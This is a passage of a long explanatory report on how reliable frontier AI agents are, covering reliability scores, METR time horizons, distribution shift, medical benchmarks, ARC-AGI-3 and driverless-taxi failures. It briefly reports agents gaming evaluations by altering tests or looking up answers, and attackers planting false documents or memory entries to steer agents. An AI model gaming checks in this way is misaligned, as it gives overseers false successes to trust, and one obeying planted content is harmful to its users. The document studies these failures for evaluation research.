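These scores make the progress look smaller than a user would find it. The τ-bench figures in the table fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, because 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts gives that figure. If so, the accuracy and consistency scores together imply that GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 tasks every time, while GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13 every time and 18 or 19 at least once. GPT-5.5 therefore solved about as many tasks every time as GPT-5.2 solved at least once, which most airlines would call a large gain in reliability. The outcome consistency scores barely reflect this gain because GPT-5.2 also gets full credit for the seven or eight tasks it failed every time.

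**Robustness.** Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed formats, and many scored close to 1. They handled reworded instructions less well, especially on GAIA, where scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that rewording can be harder for an agent than a server error. They suggest that customer-service software leaves few ways to act on a misreading, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different search.

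The fault test may have been too gentle, however. In the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it passes the fault on to the agent. If the researchers ran it this way, the agent saw only about 2% of calls fail (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Even so, GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its accuracy on GAIA. The only filter the paper describes for the rewordings removed formatting debris and very short texts, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to rewordings that changed the meaning.

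On predictability, calibration clearly improved, but changes in discrimination depended on the benchmark. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on τ-bench but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA (79%) had the worst discrimination there (0.57). On τ-bench, setting aside the tasks an agent was least sure of usually raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to pick out their own failures.

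An agent can get a high Brier score with no discrimination, meaning that its stated confidence does not help distinguish its successes from its failures. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench, but an equally accurate agent that always stated 79.5% confidence would have scored the same.

**Safety.** Recent models broke far fewer rules than Claude 3 Haiku, which broke at least one in almost two-thirds of its attempts. GPT-5.5 broke at least one in about 6% of attempts, as judged by GPT-4o. At an airline handling 1,000 requests a day, that rate would mean violations in about 64 of them. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6, above medium on their scale. That average is based on about five attempts, so it may not mean much.

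### How far the result can be trusted

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do. They tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it, and a different scaffold might change the results. A language model produced the safety scores, and the researchers still plan to check them against human judges. The equal weights are also a matter of judgement, because an auditor may want an agent to take the same steps every time, while someone using it to brainstorm would want it to vary them.

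The claim that reliability lags well behind accuracy also depends on the scale. A model that fails nearly every task can still score about 0.7 for reliability, because steady failure counts as consistent and an accuracy of 10% is easy to maintain under changed conditions. Reliability therefore has less room to rise than accuracy. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score each measure covered. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, accuracy covered 74% of that distance and reliability 63%, a small lag. On GAIA, the figures were 57% and 32%. The claim holds up for open-ended tasks like those in GAIA, but looks weak for structured ones like those in τ-bench.

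A more practical difficulty is that agents in the study rated their confidence only after finishing the task. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because it is the only one available to ordinary users of commercial models. But an agent that is supposed to stop and ask a person when in doubt has to recognise its doubt before it takes an irreversible step, such as issuing a refund. The experiment didn't test whether any of the agents could do this.

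The scores are also not failure rates in the engineering sense, which means the probability of failure over a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept this. They argue that nobody has yet agreed what counts as a failure for an AI agent, what mix of tasks it will face or what its operating conditions are, and that measurement has to start before these are settled. Pan and colleagues want all of this defined before anyone makes a reliability claim. They add that a list of incidents can give a failure rate only if someone also records exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool calls.

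Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the numbers. The Princeton scores are good enough for comparing two models or finding a weakness, but they can't show that an agent fails dangerously less than once in 1,000 tasks. By the rule of three, even an agent that got all 26 customer-service tasks right could have a failure rate of about 11%.

### Faulty answer keys

Benchmarks can also contain errors. The researchers dropped 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found problems such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions.

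The effect is large. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 has an accuracy of 51.6%, a calibration score of 0.68 and a discrimination score of 0.62 on all 50 tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* page. On the 26 verified tasks alone, the scores rise to 67.7%, 0.81 and 0.75, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. If the 24 discarded tasks were also harder for other reasons, some of this gain would be unrelated to the errors.

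A faulty answer key lowers measured calibration because an agent that is rightly confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. The same fault can raise measured consistency. If the key rejects a correct answer on all five runs, the agent appears to fail every time and gets a perfect consistency score. An ambiguous instruction can lower consistency, since the agent may interpret it differently from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability and safety improved for nearly all models on the verified tasks, while consistency and robustness showed no reliable change.

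The Princeton team also found faults in its own tests. Some agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file left in their working folder, and others looked up copies of the benchmark online. An agent that looks up answers will seem accurate, consistent and justifiably confident. Another fault lowered scores, because a missing software component made agents fail every task with an Excel file. The team fixed these faults before publishing the final results. It also corrected the outcome-consistency formula, which in the preprint gave a task zero unless every run had the same result.

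### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

One objection to measuring reliability is that it will improve on its own as models get better. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it states full confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is perfect. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and benchmark makers keep writing harder ones. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can still differ as much as the steady agent and the erratic one.

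The dashboard supports the objection more than this reply suggests. The six most accurate of the 15 agents are also the six most reliable. The formulas partly explain this. If an agent always states full confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy, so higher accuracy directly raises its reliability score. But accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in reliability, since three agents with accuracies of 50% to 53% have overall reliability scores of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80.

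An agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks would top most leaderboards, but it may still be too unreliable for critical uses. If its failures are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without one. The risk of failure can build up in the same way across the steps of a single long task. This is one reason researchers also measure time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate.

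## How does the chance of failure grow with the length of a task?

If the steps in a task are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks without an error, it could get only about one step in 950 wrong. Processing a refund takes a few steps, but planning a supply convoy may take hundreds.

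Real agents can do better than this calculation suggests because they can notice and fix their errors. If the agent above fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unfixed mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that newer models adapt to their mistakes better than older ones, though they still struggle in messier settings.

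Errors can also spread. If the convoy planner misreads a grid reference early on, the route, fuel and timings will all be based on the wrong location. They will still agree with each other, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Researchers can't work out by arithmetic alone whether agents repair errors enough to outweigh this spread, so they measure how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths.

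### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues worked at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Their measure is the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful completion times. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

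chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, T₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, 2^β. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

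### From 50% to 99%

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, succeeds 50% of the time at 4 hours 49 minutes. For 80% success, the length was only 27 minutes. Its estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026 using a larger set, were "at least 16 hours" for 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. The 80% estimates are more relevant to anyone handing work to an agent without review, and even that success rate is far too low for critical uses.

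To estimate horizons at higher success rates, one has to assume something about the shape of the curve. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest assumption, a constant hazard. The agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human-equivalent work, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every second. Its chance of success is then

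2^(−t/T₅₀)

so T₅₀ is a half-life. Ord's rationale is that a task consists of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more of them. On this model the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of it.

| Horizon | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, METR's estimate | 4 h 49 min | at least 16 h |
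| 80%, METR's estimate | 27 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 80%, constant hazard | 1 h 33 min | 5.2 h |
| 99%, constant hazard | 4 min | 14 min |
| 99%, logistic curve through METR's two values | 7 seconds | 4 min |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and for Mythos Preview they treat a lower bound of 16 hours as the exact value. The constant-hazard model seems to overestimate 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues also found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model predicts they would be about three times shorter. However, METR's 80% figure comes from the same fitted curve as its 50% figure, so it isn't an independent check on the curve's shape.

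Nobody has measured a 99% horizon well. METR explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If a mistake in the set-up made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%. By the rule of three, showing 99% success at a single length takes about 300 independent runs without a failure.

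The logistic curve may also be least reliable at the task lengths where these 99% estimates fall. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take them two. If success rates hardly change over that range, a tiny change in the success rate shifts the estimated horizon a lot. The four-minute and 14-minute estimates for Mythos Preview both fall within that range.

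### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord has since changed his mind. In a 2026 passage quoted in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), he concludes that an agent's hazard rate probably declines during a task. Other researchers had fitted curves that allow the hazard rate to change, and found a decline for leading models and a steeper decline for humans. If that is right, an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first, and a supervisor should watch the start of a task most closely.

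Zhao argues that the horizon curve can't support this conclusion, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of one kind of task and a 5% chance in each hour of another, and that tasks of every length are split evenly between the two. Its average success rate is 72.5% on one-hour tasks, 57.6% on two-hour tasks and 49.1% on three-hour tasks. For attempts that haven't yet failed, the chance of failing seems to drop from about 21% in the second hour to 15% in the third. It is constant within each kind of task, but the successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easier kind.

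Repeated runs offer a way to tell the difference. Two attempts at a one-hour task expose the agent to two hours of risk, so if the hazard is constant, the chance that both succeed should equal the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard is highest at the start, the chance that both succeed should be lower, because the agent starts twice. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data. For all five frontier models in the original release, the pairs succeeded more often than a constant or falling hazard would allow. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

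Zhao also cites an analysis of pass^4, the chance that an agent succeeds four times in a row. The task length at which this chance is 50% was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the agent's ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter.

These results could mean that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, perhaps because errors accumulate. They could also mean that the time a task takes a human is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an agent, so that the agent reliably completes some two-hour tasks and reliably fails others. The second explanation fits GPT-5's results better. It would also be better news for anyone who could tell in advance which tasks the agent would complete. Researchers would have to test the same task at different lengths to decide between the two explanations, but METR's data include each task at only one length.

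### Long tasks and cheating

METR can accurately estimate how long a task a model can handle only if its tests include enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) expanded its test set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. It warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

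Cheating can make the estimate even more uncertain. An agent cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work, for example by altering the tests that its code has to pass. METR searches its runs for cheating with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate in June 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs with cheating. The range can be so wide because the most capable models fail few tasks, so rescoring a few long ones can move the estimate far beyond the length of the longest task in the set.

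For someone who depends on the work, a cheated run is worse than an open failure because it looks like a success. Counting cheated runs as failures gives a lower estimate, which is the one to use for high-stakes work. The higher estimate may still be useful to a capability researcher if the agent could have done the task honestly.

METR has since added longer tasks and published its new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information. For the same update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgement. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful,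 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Tidy tasks and real work

Most of the tasks behind METR's curve are cleaner than real work because they are self-contained and a program can check the answer. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which says that no task involves other autonomous agents and very few penalise mistakes. The last difference matters most for high-stakes action, because an agent may be able to retry a failed command, but it can't take back a weapon it has released or a drug it has given.

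Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A horizon measured on software therefore can't be applied to target analysis or intensive care.

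Even within software and AI research, the figures from daily use are lower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's figures for its own research agents. They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. If only length mattered and the chance of failure per hour were constant, doubling the length would have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%, rather than to 35%. The kind of task made more difference than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

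Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster, by an estimate Naam cites. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, which makes its success rates hard to compare over time.

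### How fast reliability is catching up

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He is right that 50% is too low to count as reliable, but the length of task that models complete with 80% success has grown almost as fast. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 204 days for the 50% horizon and 207 days for the 80% horizon. Growth has since sped up. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, and Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of task that frontier models can complete.

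The trend is also more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

Models with longer horizons also fail less often on short tasks. Opus 4.5 failed about one in five 27-minute tasks. For Mythos Preview, which METR tested only months later, the curve through its two values gives a failure rate of about one in 20 at that length, though the two sets of tasks differ.

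If all horizons kept doubling every four months, the constant-hazard model implies that the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours about two years after the 50% horizon did. The logistic curve implies a gap of a little over two and a half years. Either way, it would happen some time in 2028. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate would take another 13 to 16 months.

METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but its evidence comes from horizons at 50% and 80% success. Both formulas also assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. An agent that misreads one instruction in 200, however short the task, would never succeed more than 99.5% of the time, and a longer time horizon would not by itself remove that error.

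## Why do models fail when conditions change?

If testers find that an agent misreads one instruction in 200, they know its error rate for instructions like the ones they used. The rate could be far higher with different users, a new sensor or an enemy who has studied the system. The way developers train models explains much of this.

### What training rewards

Engineers train a model by adjusting its parameters until its average error on a set of examples is as small as they can make it. In symbols, they look for a function f that minimises

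(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is the right answer to it, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. If new cases come from the same source as the examples, the average error on them should be similar. But the sum has no term for a kind of case that is missing from the examples. Many functions fit the examples about equally well and disagree elsewhere, and a low average error doesn't show which of them the engineers have ended up with.

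Models often fail when conditions change because they rely on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. Suppose 95% of the training pictures with a missile launcher show a concrete pad, and 95% of those without one show bare ground. A model that only looks for concrete will be right 95% of the time. If the enemy then moves its launchers into the woods and parks lorries on the pads, the model will be wrong nearly every time.

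In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. Networks could identify which system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, and that alone is a strong clue to the diagnosis. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, both from the systems it had trained on, the network gave the patient with pneumonia the higher score 93% of the time. For patients from a third hospital system, the figure was 82%.

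More varied training examples help because such shortcuts fail on some of them. Frontier models learn from huge amounts of text and images, which protects them against many ordinary changes. But the amount of data also makes it hard for a buyer, who can't inspect it, to tell which conditions are unfamiliar to the model.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Civilian example | Military example |
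|---|---|---|
| The inputs look different | A hospital replaces its X-ray machine | Snow covers ground that a drone's training images showed only in summer |
| Some cases become more or less common | Family doctors use a triage model built in a cancer clinic | An air-defence unit moves from the front to a busy airline route |
| The same signs mean something else | After a vaccination campaign, antibodies no longer show that a patient has been infected | After a ceasefire, columns of pickup trucks carry returning families, not fighters |
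| An opponent changes things on purpose | Fraudsters reword a claim until an insurer's filter passes it | An enemy sets out inflatable launchers and hides the real ones |

A system's owner can often detect changed inputs without knowing the right answers, by comparing new images statistically with old ones. If the frequencies of different kinds of case change and the owner knows the new frequencies, they can calculate the new overall error rate by weighting the error rate for each kind of case by its share. For example, a model that errs on 1% of common cases and 30% of rare ones has an overall error rate of about 1.3% when one case in 100 is rare. If half the cases are of the rare kind, the overall error rate is 15.5%.

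A change in what the inputs mean is harder to notice because the inputs look the same as before. Pan and colleagues list falling accuracy with stable inputs as one of the warning signs, but measuring accuracy requires someone to keep finding out the right answers after the system enters service. This is easier for a hospital, which usually learns within days what was wrong with a patient, than for an army, which may never learn who was in a convoy it bombed.

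A failure rate measured on random cases does not predict how often a model will fail against an opponent who searches for its weaknesses. Suppose one paint pattern in a million makes a detector miss a tank. Testers who try 3,000 random patterns will almost certainly not find it, and by the rule of three they can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. That claim is correct for random patterns, but an enemy who finds the bad pattern can paint it on every tank.

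In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into an unusual position that it misjudged, though human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. Later defences stopped the known attack, but researchers then trained new attackers that got past them. KataGo had the original weakness despite playing excellently on average, and only a deliberate search exposed it.

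An opponent can attack a language model through what it reads. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers planted false documents for an agent to retrieve, or false entries in its memory. Either could steer the agent's later actions. An intelligence assistant that reads intercepted messages and social media would be an obvious target.

### What broader training fixed

Researchers first studied these problems in image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, so an attacker may not need a copy of the target system.

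Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich (2019) added 15 kinds of accidental damage, such as fog, blur and digital noise, to a standard set of photographs. Accuracy on clean pictures had risen a great deal since 2012, but after allowing for this, newer networks withstood the damage hardly any better than older ones. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets in which the data changes between training and testing in ways that arise in real use. On one of these, a network that looked for tumours in tissue slides was right 93% of the time on slides from the hospitals it had trained on and 70% on slides from a new one.

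That year OpenAI also released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. On ordinary photographs it matched an older network's accuracy of 76%, but on sketches of the same objects it scored 60% and the older network 25%. Part of the gain may come from sketches in CLIP's training data, since the web contains plenty of them. The reason for the gain hardly matters to users whose conditions are also well represented on the web. The web has plenty of photographs of cats in the snow, but probably few thermal images of a new enemy vehicle.

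CLIP was still easy to fool on purpose. OpenAI's researchers stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on an apple, and the model labelled the apple an iPod with more than 99% confidence.

### Medical questions with the cues removed

Medical exam questions have become a common way to test whether language models rely on shortcuts, because the questions have agreed answers and researchers can alter them one feature at a time.

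Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took questions from MedQA, a standard set, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 of the 68 correctly in their original form and 57 after the change. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 65 to 54, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29.

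Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, but that standard is too strict. Rejecting every option is harder than recognising a good one, and no doctors sat both versions for comparison. The difference between models is more informative. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, fell much less than those of Llama, which doesn't. All the frontier models of 2026 are newer than these.

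In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested GPT-5 and five other models on questions that come with a medical image. They selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% of them right with the image and 38% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, so it had apparently been exploiting familiar combinations of question and options.

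GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the pictures because it often declined to answer. A hospital would want a model to decline in that situation, but the benchmark gives declining a lower score than guessing.

Some of the other results are less alarming than the warning in the paper's summary that models change their answers after trivial edits. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score from 38% to 32% when the picture was missing, but raised it slightly, from 66% to 71%, when the picture was present. In a more worrying test, the researchers took 40 questions and swapped each picture for one that fitted a different option. GPT-5's score dropped from 83% to 52%, which suggests that it sometimes kept the familiar answer after the evidence had changed. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to read.

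Models can also fail to report that an input is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) found that frontier models readily described medical images they had not been given, including signs of disease. Their scores fell markedly when researchers told them to guess without an image instead of letting them assume there was one. If the image feed to such a system failed, its operator might receive a detailed finding instead of an error message.

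Rewording alone seems to reduce accuracy less than removing cues or adding false information does. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), a study of small models, putting questions into lay language did not reduce GPT-4.1-Nano's accuracy. Inserting false content lowered it from 66% to 58%, though the confidence intervals overlap. In the Princeton tests described earlier, rewording caused larger losses on open-ended web tasks.

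Models can also become less accurate over the course of a conversation. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested models on medical questions while adding context over several turns to steer them away from the right answer. It reports that this cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini by 39% on average, and by 45% when the model also had standing instructions from its developer.

Multiple-choice tests may make models look more accurate than they would be in practice, where diagnosing a patient or identifying an object on radar doesn't come with a list of possible answers. *Green Shielding* (2026) found that hiding the options reduced accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA, though by only 3.9% on MedXpertQA, another medical test set.

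### Games nobody has seen before

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar conditions. It consists of 135 hand-made games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also made the private games, which decide the official scores, deliberately unlike the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them completed it without having seen it before.

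The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The harsh formula doesn't explain a score that low, since completing only the easy first level of every game at human efficiency would have earned nearly 7%.

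The foundation's staff then studied 160 replays of two slightly later models, which also scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the models repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. A tester who watched only that level would have recorded a success, but the second level depended on the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing, and the model never recovered.

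Scores rose quickly after that. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra in September. The foundation tested Astra with its Standard harness, a minimal program that shows the model each screen and carries forward any notes the model saves. The March set-up also carried forward the model's replies, so the 0.50% and 62.7% scores are nearly like-for-like.

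On the same games, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With this harness, it still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none". OpenAI had already described the effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with such settings, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A widely shared comparison then mixed the two harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% with the Standard one. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake.

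These results show that language models can work out unfamiliar rules, and that some of the earlier failures occurred because the surrounding software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Buyers of systems for critical use could therefore get very different reliability from two contractors who install the same model.

A score can also rise because the test has become more familiar to the model. The foundation believes this happened to its two earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for the colours, although nobody had given it the code. A company could also generate millions of similar games and train on them. After Opus 5's result, The Decoder reported independent tests that suggested narrower gains. Opus 5 improved less on a private puzzle benchmark, and did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on puzzles that combined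 rules in a less familiar way. The score alone doesn't show how much of Astra's gain comes from better adaptation.

The games are forgiving because they have fixed rules and no opponent, nothing changes until the player moves, and a bad experiment wastes only a few actions. An agent in charge of a weapon can't learn the rules of a new situation by trial and error. The 99.9% also measures efficiency over 55 games, so it isn't a failure rate. By the rule of three, even a model that completed all 55 could fail on about 5% of similar games.

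### Driverless taxis in rare conditions

Driverless taxis, which operate where a mistake can't be undone, show how extensively trained and tested machine-learning software behaves when something rare happens. Their failure rates don't carry over to frontier models, because the taxis run on specialised driving software rather than general-purpose language models.

In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said in its recall notice that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Both cars made the same mistake because they ran the same software, which is known as a common-cause failure.

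Two years later, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that replies came late and waiting cars added to the congestion. The software was already designed to handle dead lights, but the human backup had been sized for a normal day, when far fewer lights are out.

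Failures may have clustered in earlier road tests too. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. Allowing for this, Waymo's rate showed no clear improvement over the two years, while the rates for Cruise and Pony AI fell. Leaving autonomous mode is not a crash, and Waymo's researchers later found that its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. But that average mostly reflects ordinary traffic, and would be much the same whether or not the cars could recognise a pickup towed backwards.

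## How often do frontier models err in consequential civilian work?

Waymo can calculate a crash rate because it records both its crashes and the miles its cars drive. When a language model gives a doctor or a lawyer bad advice, usually nobody records the mistake or how many answers the model gave in total. Researchers therefore test models on prepared cases and have the answers graded by experts, or by software checked against experts. Medicine has the most studies of this kind.

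### Harmful medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. The benchmark lists 4,249 actions an adviser might recommend, and three doctors rated the harm or benefit of each. Recommending a harmful action is an error of commission, and failing to recommend a necessary one is an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave it the most serious rating.

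The first version, from December 2025, covered 31 models. The best gave advice with potential for severe harm in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. A 2026 revision covers 20 models and four specialised clinical tools, and adds ten variants of each case. Its rates of such advice range from 2.9% to 24.6%.

The two versions aren't directly comparable because the grading changed. Both include an imaginary adviser that never recommends any treatment or test. Its rate of severe harm rose from 29% to 37%, although its behaviour stayed the same. The best system's rate fell from about 30% of the imaginary adviser's rate to about 8% of it, so the best systems have probably improved.

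In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest safety score in the first version of the benchmark, advised giving the dose more slowly, with extra medication.

Omissions make up more than 80% of severe errors in the revised study, partly because of how the benchmark works. In the first version, omissions were 77% of the models' severe errors, but they were also 64% of those made by a program that picked actions at random. The grading software can also mark an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Omissions are still a serious problem, because a doctor reading a plan can spot a dangerous drug more easily than a missing test.

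*IatroBench* (2026) also found that all six models it covers scored worse for harm by omission than for harm by commission. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and only 0.09 for commission, so a model that rarely recommends anything dangerous can still leave out a lot. Claude Opus, which had the lowest omission score of the six, also did the grading, so the ranking deserves some caution.

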